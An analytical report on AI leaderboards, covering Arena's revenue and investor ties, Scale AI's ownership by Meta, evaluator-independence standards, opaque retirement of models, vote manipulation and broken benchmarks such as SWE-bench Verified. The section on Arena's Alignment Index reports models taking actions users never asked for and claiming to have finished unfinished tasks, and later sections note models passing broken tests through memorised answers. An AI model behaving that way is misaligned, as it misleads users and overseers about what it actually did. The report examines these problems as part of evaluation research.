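The most common tie between a lab and a leaderboard operator is that the lab pays the operator for a service, so the operator risks losing money if it annoys the lab. In finance this is called issuer-pays, because the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. Design Arena is a clear example among leaderboards. Sacra attributes Design Arena's rapid growth mainly to evaluation contracts with leading labs, and says a small number of large customers provide most of the revenue.

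A different tie exists when the same investor owns part of an operator and part of a lab that the operator ranks. The investor gains when the lab does well, even if the operator's staff have no financial stake in it. The tie is more direct if the lab itself owns part of the operator, as Meta does with Scale AI.

Whoever writes a test also has influence, because they decide which abilities count and see the answers first. Surge AI sells training data to labs and also ranks their models on tests it has written. Its *DAYJOB* test includes 50 professional tax assignments, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts. Surge AI has a reason to publish hard tests in fields where it has data to sell, since labs can see from a low score what they are missing, though this arrangement doesn't obviously favour any particular lab. OpenAI created a similar tie between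 a lab and a test when it commissioned FrontierMath.

Finally, conflicts of interest can arise when staff move between employers. Contrary Research notes that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, had been a student researcher at Google DeepMind, and that his co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang had done research at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Computer science students often take such posts, and having held one is a weak tie, much weaker than waiting for a job offer from a lab whose models you are evaluating.

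### How Arena makes its money

Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a legal entity for Arena and gave the project grants before its founders had committed to starting a business, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Angelopoulos. When they committed in April 2025, LMArena said it hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their work.

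The company has since raised $450 million in three rounds.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Annualised revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | a16z, UC Investments | None from evaluations |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | Over $100 million |

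The first valuation comes from *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, and the October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). UC Investments manages money for the University of California, where the project began, so the university also profits from Arena's growth.

The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025. It offered customers detailed evaluations based on Arena users' votes, representative samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. Felicis wrote that the world's leading model developers were already using the service, and the copy of the TechCrunch article lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Arena's partners. Other companies also buy evaluations to find out which model suits their work.

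In June 2026 Angelopoulos announced that Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $100 million. That is about $8.3 million a month, and Arena hadn't yet earned $100 million in total.

Arena's customers also haven't promised to keep spending at that rate. Constantin reports that Angelopoulos acknowledged the income was consumption-based, so customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed subscription. Sacra thinks a few large customers probably account for much of it. A lab that provided a fifth of the revenue could take away up to $20 million a year by ordering fewer evaluations, without having to cancel a contract or quarrel in public.

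AI labs are known to have paid Arena for evaluations, but none appears among the investors it has named, although the list in its May 2025 announcement ended with "and others". Some accounts confuse these customers with investors. TechCrunch introduced a podcast interview with the founders by saying that the companies they rank "are also their backers". A summary of the same interview, Equity's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among the investors.

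### Who pays the others

| Operator | Main sources of money | Tie to ranked labs |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Evaluations sold to labs and other companies; venture capital | Customers; investors |
| Design Arena | Evaluations and preference data sold to labs | Customers |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private benchmarking | Customers |
| Epoch AI | Charitable grants and commissioned work | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath |
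| Scale AI | Training data sold to labs and other customers | Customers; Meta owns a large stake; Scale AI writes tests |
| MLCommons | Its members | Members help set the rules and compete under them |

Arena's whole business is evaluations, while Scale AI is a data company that runs leaderboards as a sideline. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates Scale AI's annualised revenue at $1.5 billion, fifteen times Arena's in June 2026. A data company can afford to give its rankings away as advertising, so its conflict of interest comes from its data contracts, even if no lab ever pays it for a test.

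A nonprofit has no shareholders seeking a return, but its funders may still have a stake in the results, as OpenAI did when it funded FrontierMath. A grant can also tie a nonprofit to a lab if the donor owns shares in that lab.

### Is Arena neutral by design?

When asked about their customers, Arena's founders cite "structural neutrality", meaning that the way Arena works would prevent favouritism even if someone at the company wanted it. This claim rests on four premises, each at least partly true.

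Users cast the votes, and according to Equity, an open-source program turns them into scores, so employees cannot favour a model by awarding it points. But Arena's staff still decide how often each model appears, which votes to discard as suspicious, and whether the default ranking corrects for style.

Such decisions can change a score without anyone altering a vote. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles, and Arena introduces a filter that discards 200 of those votes, 150 of which had gone against the model. The model has now won 4,950 of 9,800, or 50.5%, which raises its score by about 3.5 points, half the gap between the top two models in late November 2026. The filter might be sensible, and Arena's staff might not know whom it helps. However, an operator that could choose between several sensible filters could favour a customer to some extent.

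The second premise is that nobody can pay for a rank. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the public leaderboard is a charity, and that labs can't pay to add or remove a model. There is no evidence that any lab has done so. But a lab can pay for information that helps it earn a higher rank. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of another interview, compares the paid service to a "full body scan" of a model, with separate results for mathematics, coding and following instructions. If the results show that voters dislike how a model handles long conversations, the lab can fix this before the next release. The training experiment with Cohere's small model suggests that such information is useful.

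Arena openly sells labs help with improving their models. Sacra compares the company to Nielsen, which measures television audiences. Broadcasters pay Nielsen and use its figures to make more popular programmes, and few people consider that cheating. But advertisers also pay Nielsen, and they have a reason to object to inflated figures because they don't want to be charged for viewers who aren't there. Arena's equivalent of the advertisers is the companies that buy evaluations to choose a model. Arena depends less on the labs it ranks as these companies provide a larger share of its revenue.

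Private testing further weakens the second premise. If labs pay for the battles their unreleased models use, Arena earns more from a lab that tests 27 variants than from one that tests a single model. Arena would then profit from the practice that most distorts its ranking, even without selling places in it.

Arena also promises to rank public models for free. In its September 2025 announcement, LMArena said it would evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The promise is valuable to small labs and university groups, but it doesn't cover how soon a model will appear or how many battles it will get. LMArena also promised to reserve "a sizable portion" of battles for public and open-source models, without giving a number. Battles cost money to run. According to Latent Space, most of the $100 million that Arena raised in 2025 was to go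 on inference, the cost of running models to answer users' questions. An operator with a limited budget has to decide how much of it to spend on a model whose lab pays nothing.

The last premise is that Arena would destroy its business if it took bribes. According to TBPN Digest, even a nine-figure payment for first place wouldn't be worth it, because nobody would trust the rankings afterwards. Credit rating agencies made a similar argument before 2008. The argument is strong for an open bribe, because employees or rival labs would probably expose it.

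The argument is weaker for small favours. In October 2026, investors valued Arena at about 31 times its June revenue, so losing a customer worth $20 million a year might lower its value by $620 million. If exposure would wipe out Arena's full $3.1 billion value, giving in to that customer would be the better choice financially whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%. Selling first place would carry a much higher risk of exposure. Settling a borderline dispute in the customer's favour might carry hardly any, because Arena could sincerely defend the decision.

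Competition between labs limits favouritism towards any one lab, since OpenAI would complain if Google got special treatment. But it doesn't prevent policies that suit all of Arena's big customers, such as letting labs hide the scores of rejected variants. OpenAI and Google have little reason to object to this policy, and the readers it misleads don't pay Arena.

Arena hasn't always sided with large labs. It publicly criticised Meta over the experimental Maverick, although that was five months before Arena began selling evaluations. Better evidence comes from April 2026, when labs were already paying Arena and it began marking scores that rest on private votes as preliminary, which makes a launch somewhat less impressive.

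a16z, one of Arena's backers, listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's substantial challenges, which implies that Arena's structure alone does not guarantee neutrality. In the same post, a16z hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval for AI.

Arena also funds some of the people best placed to criticise it. Its Academic Partnerships Program, announced in February 2026, pays for independent research on AI evaluation. Researchers who hope for a second grant have a reason to soften their criticism of Arena, though the programme may well produce better methods, and university researchers have few other sources of money for this work.

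### Investors who also back labs

Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed co-led Arena's October 2026 funding round. Khosla invested in OpenAI in 2019. Lightspeed led a large funding round for Anthropic in March 2025 and first invested in Arena that same year, according to its *Arena*. If both firms have kept their shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, each owns part of a lab that Arena ranks.

A venture firm's stake in a lab can easily be worth more than its stake in Arena. Suppose a fund owns 10% of Arena, worth $310 million, and 1% of a lab worth $500 billion. The lab stake is worth $5 billion, so a 0.1% rise in the lab's value would earn the fund $5 million. Latent Space's summary credits excitement over Nano Banana, a Google image model that Arena's users tried under that code name, with moving billions of dollars in stock. That may overstate Arena's influence, but it suggests why a lab's shareholders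 would care about the rankings.

An investor who cares about Arena's ranking can't change it directly, because the votes come from strangers. A partner at Khosla Ventures, for example, would have to persuade Arena's staff to alter the method or make an exception to a rule, and someone might disclose it. Khosla and Lightspeed would also want different results, since Khosla gains if OpenAI ranks first and Lightspeed gains if Anthropic does.

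Influence on general policy is more plausible, because investors can advise on which customers to pursue, how much data to release and how much private testing to allow. OpenAI and Anthropic often have the same interests on these questions, and so do their shareholders. University groups and small labs have no investor in Arena to speak for them. The opposing stakes are therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of influence.

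Arena could easily reduce this conflict of interest by publishing its investors' holdings in the labs it ranks and keeping investors with such holdings out of decisions about ranking rules. It has named most of its investors, but readers have to work out for themselves which ones also own part of a lab.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta, already a Scale AI customer, bought 49% of the company in a deal that valued it at $29 billion. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

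After Meta acquired nearly half of Scale AI, Scale AI continued to rank models from Meta and its competitors. Its SEAL leaderboards depend on keeping the questions secret from labs, and Meta might find it easier to get them than a lab with no stake in the company. Scale AI could prevent this by keeping the questions away from anyone who deals with Meta, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

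Scale AI also created Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Many labs and other leaderboard operators use this collection of very hard academic questions. A buyer who avoids Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards because of Meta's stake in the company may therefore still rely on a test that Scale AI helped write.

Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, five months before Meta invested in Scale AI, so Meta couldn't have shaped the original questions as an owner. Tests that Scale AI has written since the investment deserve more scrutiny.

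One way to look for an effect is to compare Meta's results on Scale AI's tests with its results on similar tests by other operators, before and after June 2025. If Meta's models had usually ranked sixth on both kinds of test before the deal, but afterwards ranked third on Scale AI's and still sixth elsewhere, that would be suspicious. It wouldn't be proof, because the new tests might cover subjects in which Meta had improved. Comparing results on someone else's questions in the same subjects could rule out that explanation.

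A low rank for Meta's models on one of Scale AI's leaderboards wouldn't prove that Scale is independent, because a company can favour its owner's models and still rank them low if they are weak.

### The Alignment Index

Arena released its Alignment Index alongside the news of its $200 million funding round in October 2026. The first version covered 27 models and about 90,000 sessions. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three kinds of failure that Arena checks for in the index. A model may take actions the user didn't ask for, attribute a statement or fact to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when it hasn't, which Arena calls "deceptive completion".

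Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, had just co-led Arena's funding round. When it announced the funding, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was beginning to fill that role.

The coincidence is not evidence of bias. If six labs each had an equal chance of first place, and the round's two lead investors held shares in two of them, one of those two labs would come first a third of the time without any favouritism. If Anthropic had led the index, a suspicious reader could have pointed to Lightspeed instead. Evidence of bias would include an unjustified change of method that moved OpenAI up, or an outside recalculation that gave a different order.

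The index does depend more on the operator's judgement than the voting leaderboard does. On the text ranking, voters decide which answer is better. For the index, someone at Arena has to define an unauthorised action and decide how serious it is compared with a false claim of success. Take two imaginary models with these failure rates:

| | Unauthorised actions | Deceptive completion | Average, equal weights | Average, unauthorised actions counted double |
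|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Model B | 4% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

Model B ranks higher if all failures count equally, but model A does if unauthorised actions count double. Either weighting is reasonable, since deleting a file without permission may well be worse than lying about having finished a report. An operator that chose the weights after seeing the results could pick the winner without falsifying any data.

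Random error is a smaller problem. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model had about 3,300, and a failure rate of 3% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a model that rarely fails from one that often does, but too large to distinguish models ranked next to each other.

The first premise of structural neutrality therefore protects the index less than it protects the text ranking. Arena could make up for this by fixing and publishing the definitions and weights before each new set of results. It could also show how the order changes under other reasonable weights, so that readers could see which places depend on Arena's choices.

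### AEF-1 and the reasonable-person test

Evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour have written rules about their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

Under AEF-1, the system provider, usually the lab, must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Most other ties are allowed, but the evaluator must publicly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the provider or one of its direct competitors, and the evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor holds in it.

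METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and belongs to the Forum, has a broader test in its own conflict-of-interest policy. Its staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all this.

METR's test can catch conflicts that a fixed list would miss. A checklist that asks only about current employment will miss a job offer, but a reasonable person would want to know about both. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine what an outsider would think. People tend to trust their colleagues, and an evaluator with a conflict may be slow to see why it would worry an outsider.

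OpenAI pays Arena for evaluations, an early investor in OpenAI co-led Arena's latest funding round, and Arena has just published an index in which OpenAI's models do well. Under this test, a reasonable person who learned these facts might trust the index somewhat less, even if they accepted that nobody had tampered with it. If Arena published the facts alongside the index's definitions and weights, readers could at least judge how much they mattered.

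### Bak-Coleman's objections

Two blog posts from late 2026 argue that these rules don't make evaluators independent. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) published the first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, on 28 November. It traces the money behind the Forum's members. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He stresses that his complaint is about this structure and how the public will see it, whatever the individuals intend. He asks how people would react if oil companies' shareholders funded the organisations that inspected oil companies.

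People involved in AEF-1 responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to the standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied that the standard is full of loopholes. He reports no other response.

Bak-Coleman's simplest objection is that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for a lab during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or is about to join. Scientific journals also ask about the past, and *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, while the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The example is good evidence that the question is too narrow. But his link goes to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks,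 which makes the example poor evidence that it was hiding something.

Another objection is that AEF-1 bars the lab under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival lab from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors (outside evaluators who work within a lab). Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

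He also objects that the rules are too lenient about relatives and colleagues, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could report no ties of its own while depending on a charity whose founder made a fortune from an AI lab.

His objection about future access is the hardest to fix. An evaluator needs the lab's permission to come back and may not get it after writing a harsh report. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every evaluator that works with labs has the same problem. A guaranteed right to return would help, and so would a common fund that paid evaluators on behalf of all labs. Tech Policy Press has published a plan for such a fund.

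Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". His cases show ties that the checklist misses or permits, but they don't show that an evaluator softened a finding, and he says himself that a conflict can exist without that happening. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could also cover a job offer or a sister's shares, even without a specific question about them. Bak-Coleman is right, though, that a specific question works better than a general duty, since people answer the questions they are given.

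A ban on all ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because they learned it at a lab. Bak-Coleman himself cites a compromise used in medicine. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to an affected company may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendation. A leaderboard operator could similarly let an engineer with Google shares maintain the voting software but give them no say in a dispute over one of Google's scores.

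### Does AEF-1 cover leaderboards?

AEF-1 is poorly suited to leaderboards. Its questions are written for an evaluator who examines one provider's system and reports on it, whereas Arena ranks hundreds of models from competing labs and continually recalculates their scores. An operator could fill in the checklist voluntarily, but some questions would produce odd answers.

AEF-1 is hard to apply to leaderboards mainly because it distinguishes a provider from its competitors, and every lab on a leaderboard is both. When Scale AI ranks a Meta model, Meta is the provider, and the test under AEF-1 would be whether Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI amounts to control. When Scale AI ranks a Google model on the same page, Meta is a competitor, and the stake only needs to be disclosed. But moving Meta's model up one place moves another model down, so the stake affects both scores equally. A standard for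 leaderboards would have to include a test of an owner's influence over the whole table.

The rule on control would also do little about Arena's main conflict, which is that it depends on the labs it ranks for much of its income. No single lab is known to control Arena, and a large customer is not an owner, so Arena would probably pass that part of the standard. The duty to disclose could be more useful if it required figures, such as the share of revenue from ranked labs and the share from the largest of them. Readers could then distinguish an operator with fifty customers of similar size from one that would lose a third of its income if it displeased a single lab.

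## Who makes the rules and whether outsiders can check them

Most operators control nearly every decision about their leaderboard, including which models to list, how often to show each one, when to remove it, how to weight the results and when to change the method. An operator with a conflict of interest can act on it through any of these decisions. Labs can complain and outsiders can sometimes recalculate the scores, but neither can overrule the operator.

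### What operators decide alone

Arena makes all these decisions itself, under rules it writes. In its 2025 policy, LMArena admitted that its choice of new models was "rather ad-hoc" and depended on what seemed to interest the community. The current policy sets conditions a model must meet to be added, but no deadline for adding a model that meets them.

Arena also says that public models usually have equal chances of appearing in a battle, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April 2026 version gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. The later version omits this example, so readers now know less about which models benefit.

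Since July 2025 Arena has announced changes to its methods in a fairly candid public changelog. In September 2026 it redefined "steerability", one of the signals it uses to rank AI agents. The old score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake straight after the user corrected it. The new one also gives credit for needing fewer corrections, which Arena said the newest models had not been getting. Twelve days later it changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and reported that many models had shifted.

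Both changes seem sensible, but Arena announced them after making them and promised recalculated past scores "soon". The change to steerability favoured the newest models, and some of the labs that develop them pay Arena. On the day of the announcement, outsiders could not tell how much each lab had gained.

The changelog is also incomplete. Arena wrote in a July 2026 entry that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now count only votes cast since 1 July, but didn't explain why. Between April and October, Arena limited its table to labs' own models, a change that doesn't appear in the log up to 26 October. The log does show that Arena introduced the "preliminary" label for privately tested models on 18 September 2025, seven months earlier than the date on the policy containing the rule suggests.

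Google runs Android Bench, a fixed-task leaderboard that tests how well models, including its own Gemini models, write Android software. According to Android Developers' *Changelog*, on 8 July 2026 Google added eight models, archived six and moved the whole test to new software. Google didn't explain in the log why it archived the six models.

| | Arena | Android Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models to list and remove | Arena | Google |
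| Published reasons for removal | Examples, but no fixed rule | None in the changelog |
| Are changes of method announced? | Yes, in a changelog | Yes, in a changelog |
| Can a lab appeal? | It can send feedback by email or GitHub | The changelog mentions no procedure |

Like these two operators, AI evaluations generally have no appeals process, although important exams for people do, as Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken*. An appeal would be most useful where the operator must use judgement, for example in deciding whether a lab's released model is the one it tested.

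### Models that stop appearing

On Arena, a model can stop appearing in battles and keep its place in the table. In spring 2025 Arena officially listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 hardly appeared in battles any more, and called these "silently deprecated". The two groups must overlap, since they add up to 252. Between 158 and 196 models therefore hardly appeared in battles but were not on the official list.

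Arena's rule at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the lab that made it had two newer models in the same series "and/or" more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't apply this rule because Arena hadn't defined "same series", prices differ between hosting companies, and "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. They also found inactive models that didn't meet the criteria.

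Since June 2025, Arena has promised a public list of models retired from battles. This helps, but the original complaint was about models that the software almost never picked, even though it still could, and such models may not count as retired. Arena has also replaced its numerical thresholds for retiring a model with examples of why it might do so. Monthly battle counts for every model would be more informative than the list.

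Singh and colleagues propose that Arena retire the bottom 30% of each type of model (closed, open-weight and fully open-source). That would spread removals evenly across the types, but it would sometimes keep a weak open model and drop a better closed one.

### How a missing opponent distorts scores

Arena's formula can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as matches against other models link them and users keep asking similar questions. Removing models can undermine both conditions.

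Suppose model B beats model D 90% of the time on English prompts but only 20% of the time on Russian ones. If half their battles are in each language, B wins 55% overall, which gives it a 35-point lead. If Arena retires D while nearly all the prompts are still in English, B's recorded win rate against D is about 90%, which gives it a 382-point lead. Those wins still count toward B's rating after more of the prompts are in Russian, when B would often lose to D.

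Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, using the same win rates for two unnamed types of task. Retiring model D halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, distorted the ranks of all four models, including the three that stayed. Two ranked too high and two too low. Arena's real prompts have also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

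The other danger is that the models split into groups that are never compared with each other. If no old model has ever faced a new one, adding 300 points to every new model wouldn't change the formula's predictions for any battle that had taken place, so the votes couldn't show which group was better. If only 20 battles linked the groups, the estimated gap between them would still have a margin of error of about 150 points either way.

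These are constructed examples, and Singh and colleagues didn't find an actual split in Arena's data. Arena still counts old votes involving retired models, which helps keep the models in the table linked by comparisons. Voters also compare today's leading models with each other constantly, so their order is probably fairly reliable. Comparisons between models from 2023 and 2026 are much less reliable, which matters mainly to people who use the table to measure progress over several years.

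### Three levels of checking

Outsiders can check a published score in three ways. They can recompute it by running the operator's released data through the scoring formula. They can rerun the test by putting the questions to the models again. Or they can authenticate the data by confirming that real people cast the votes, that the named model wrote the answers, and that the operator left nothing out.

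Students can recompute a ranking from Arena data as coursework. *Ranking Large Language Models with LMArena*, from Model AI Assignments, estimates that the work takes six to ten hours for students who can program in Python, including an analysis of style. LMArena has released the code behind all its leaderboards for anyone to use.

Outsiders have difficulty getting enough data to check the rankings. The code comes with an example that ranks models from LMArena's "140k" dataset, and 140,000 votes would be about 1.5% of the 9.2 million behind the November 2026 text ranking. In a random sample of that size, a model with 20,000 votes would have only about 300, and its margin of error would grow from 5 points to about 39. Such a sample is large enough to test the formula but far too small to show which model is first. Singh and colleagues had more data in 2025, about 1.9 million public battles.

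Arena also filters votes before it releases them. When it strengthened its filters in July 2025, it said that removing repeated prompts discarded about 10% of votes, and that under 4% of votes came from conversations in which users tried to identify a model. Anyone with only the remaining votes can't check whether the filters treated all models alike.

Outsiders can more easily recompute the scores on a fixed test if the operator publishes the result for every question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OpenS2V-Eval* does this for a video-generation benchmark, in a grid of 19 models and 181 test items. Only 68% of the cells contain a result, so readers can check whether the ranking depends on how they treat the missing results.

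To check a score by rerunning the test, an outsider may need to know which company hosted the model as well as the model's name. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same model on the same 128 office tasks through two hosting companies. It scored 26.12 with the first and 62.25 with the second. The first company rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks had thirteen, and the second cut off long answers. Anyone who reran the test without knowing the host could easily conclude that the original score was false. Stenstrom and colleagues do not name a third host because its terms forbid benchmarking, and they admit that no outsider could reproduce that result.

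| Type of leaderboard | Recompute | Rerun | Authenticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, such as Arena | Partly, from released votes | Only with new voters and new questions | No |
| Fixed test with public questions | Yes, if results for each question are public | Yes, while the model is available | Partly, by rerunning it |
| Fixed test with secret questions | Only if results for each question are public | No | No |
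| Scores that labs report themselves | Rarely | Yes, if the test and model are available | Only if someone independent ran or witnessed the test |

Voting leaderboards are the hardest for outsiders to check. An auditor would need the raw records, including discarded votes and information about the voters, and Arena can't publish those without exposing its users. It could show them to an auditor who agreed to keep them confidential. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also began offering rankings in July 2026 from preference models trained on its users' votes. Outsiders could reproduce such a ranking exactly if Arena released the preference model and the prompts.

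### Secret questions

Labs can train on the answers if an operator publishes its questions, but if the questions are secret, readers can't tell whether they are fair or whether the answer key is right. Secrecy is partly why the errors in FrontierMath stayed hidden.

A secret test can also be unfair even if it contains no errors. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that can each solve half of all possible questions. If the test makers pick only questions that the first model solves and the second doesn't, the first scores 100% and the second 0%. They think Humanity's Last Exam has a milder version of this problem, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any model tested later. Readers know about this because the organisers disclosed it, but the operator of a secret test could select questions the same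 way without telling anyone.

One compromise is to keep questions secret for a limited time. Wohnig and colleagues propose that operators replace some questions in each round and publish the old ones. Before testing, the operator would also publish a hash of the questions, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Once the questions are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the operator didn't swap them after seeing the results.

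A hash can't show that the questions were good or that no lab saw them early. Replacing questions is also expensive. An operator that renewed a fifth of a 500-question test every three months would have to write 400 questions a year, and an error could still stay hidden for 15 months.

Other operators keep only part of the test secret. Stenstrom and colleagues publish their procedure but keep their tasks secret, so another company can apply the method to its own documents but can't check the published scores. VIDRAFT (2026), a Korean start-up, runs a leaderboard for predicting the properties of drugs and withholds the answers for 18,382 compounds, which makes sense when finding an answer requires a laboratory.

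VIDRAFT's launch also shows how much one technical choice can matter. On one dataset, the same model's score differed by 0.211 depending on whether the data were split by date or at random. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale and a perfect model scores 1, so the difference was more than two-fifths of the range between them.

### How few votes can change the order

In the mid-November 2026 ranking, Google's leading model had 4,273 votes and was 4 points ahead of the next model. Near even odds, 4 points correspond to about 0.6% of a model's votes, so the lead would have disappeared if 25 voters had preferred the other answer. Given the two models' margins of error, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that voters actually preferred the second model.

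New models' scores are the easiest to move. A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place in the table, would gain 25 points if 36 of its losses had been wins, or if it received about 78 extra wins. In that ranking, 25 points separated eighth place from first. A model with 20,000 votes would need twenty times as many changed or extra votes. Luck alone rarely moves a score by 25 points.

The same arithmetic applies to dishonest votes, and betting on Arena's rankings gives some people a reason to cast them. Singh and colleagues cite research which found that people could identify which model had written an answer and cheaply manipulate a voting leaderboard. They add that Arena may make this easier by telling labs when a test begins and which code name their model has.

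Arena uses Google's reCAPTCHA to block bots, limits the votes from each internet address, looks for malicious users and discards votes that look arbitrary. Random pairing also slows down dishonest voters, because one who met a particular model in 3% of battles would need more than 2,000 battles to give it 78 votes. This protection is weaker for new and leading models if Arena shows them more often.

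Outsiders can't tell how well these defences work. Singh and colleagues say they couldn't investigate manipulation properly without the raw data, and Arena's changelog describes the filter for arbitrary votes in only two sentences. A full description would let researchers check whether the filter discards honest votes, but it would also help dishonest voters avoid it.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

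Even a public benchmark can mislead people for a long time if nobody checks its tasks thoroughly. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report or change request from an open-source software project and writes code to address it. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests to check whether the code works. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of these tasks that people had reviewed to remove broken and vague ones.

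It became the standard coding score in announcements of new models. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines a manager who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the best models. Some tests rejected correct solutions over a detail the task never specified, such as a function name. Others checked for behaviour the task hadn't mentioned. The tasks had also been public for so long that models might have memorised them.

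OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew this advice in July after auditing the public part of that test. Five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and about 30% of all the tasks were broken. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had rejected all correct solutions, no model could have scored much above 70% by solving the tasks as written. So some of the broken tasks must have been passable, or models had somehow learned what the hidden tests required.

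OpenAI deserves some credit for criticising a benchmark it had created and later the replacement it had recommended. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks were broken. Nobody else could recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks, so buyers who had relied on those scores couldn't find out how wrong they were.

Labs have since begun to add warnings to their own results. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure for Claude Opus 4.7. Labs also report scores on private tests. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI didn't describe the test's contents or give results for other labs' models, and outsiders can't check the score at any of the three levels.

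### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the operator did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the operator would publish a separate score for that part. Labs would have to do the same for their internal tests.

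The separate score could make the most difference to buyers. Take a test with 350 sound tasks and 150 broken ones:

| | Sound tasks passed | Broken tasks passed | Overall score | Score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 330 of 350 | 20 of 150 | 70% | 94% |
| Model B | 300 of 350 | 70 of 150 | 74% | 86% |

Model B leads overall, perhaps because it has memorised answers that pass the faulty tests. A buyer who wants a model to fix new bugs should probably choose model A, but can see this only from the separate score.

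The proposal has drawbacks. OpenAI needed five engineers for each suspicious task, which a university group may not be able to afford. Publishing a test's unstated requirements would also help labs train for it, so operators of secret tests could release only the number and type of errors. Finally, the operator would write the audit trail, so a dishonest one could invent a review, although a detailed false record is riskier than saying nothing.

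Ganhotra wrote about coding tests, but the idea would also suit Arena. Its audit trail could show how many votes each filter removed from each model and how much that changed the model's score. This would show whether the filters favour anyone, without exposing any conversations.

### None of 1,108 results verified

Hugging Face already has a way to mark better-supported scores. In February 2026 it began letting labs store test results alongside their models, and its site assembles leaderboards from those results. Other people can submit results too. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) promised "verified" badges to prove that a result can be reproduced.

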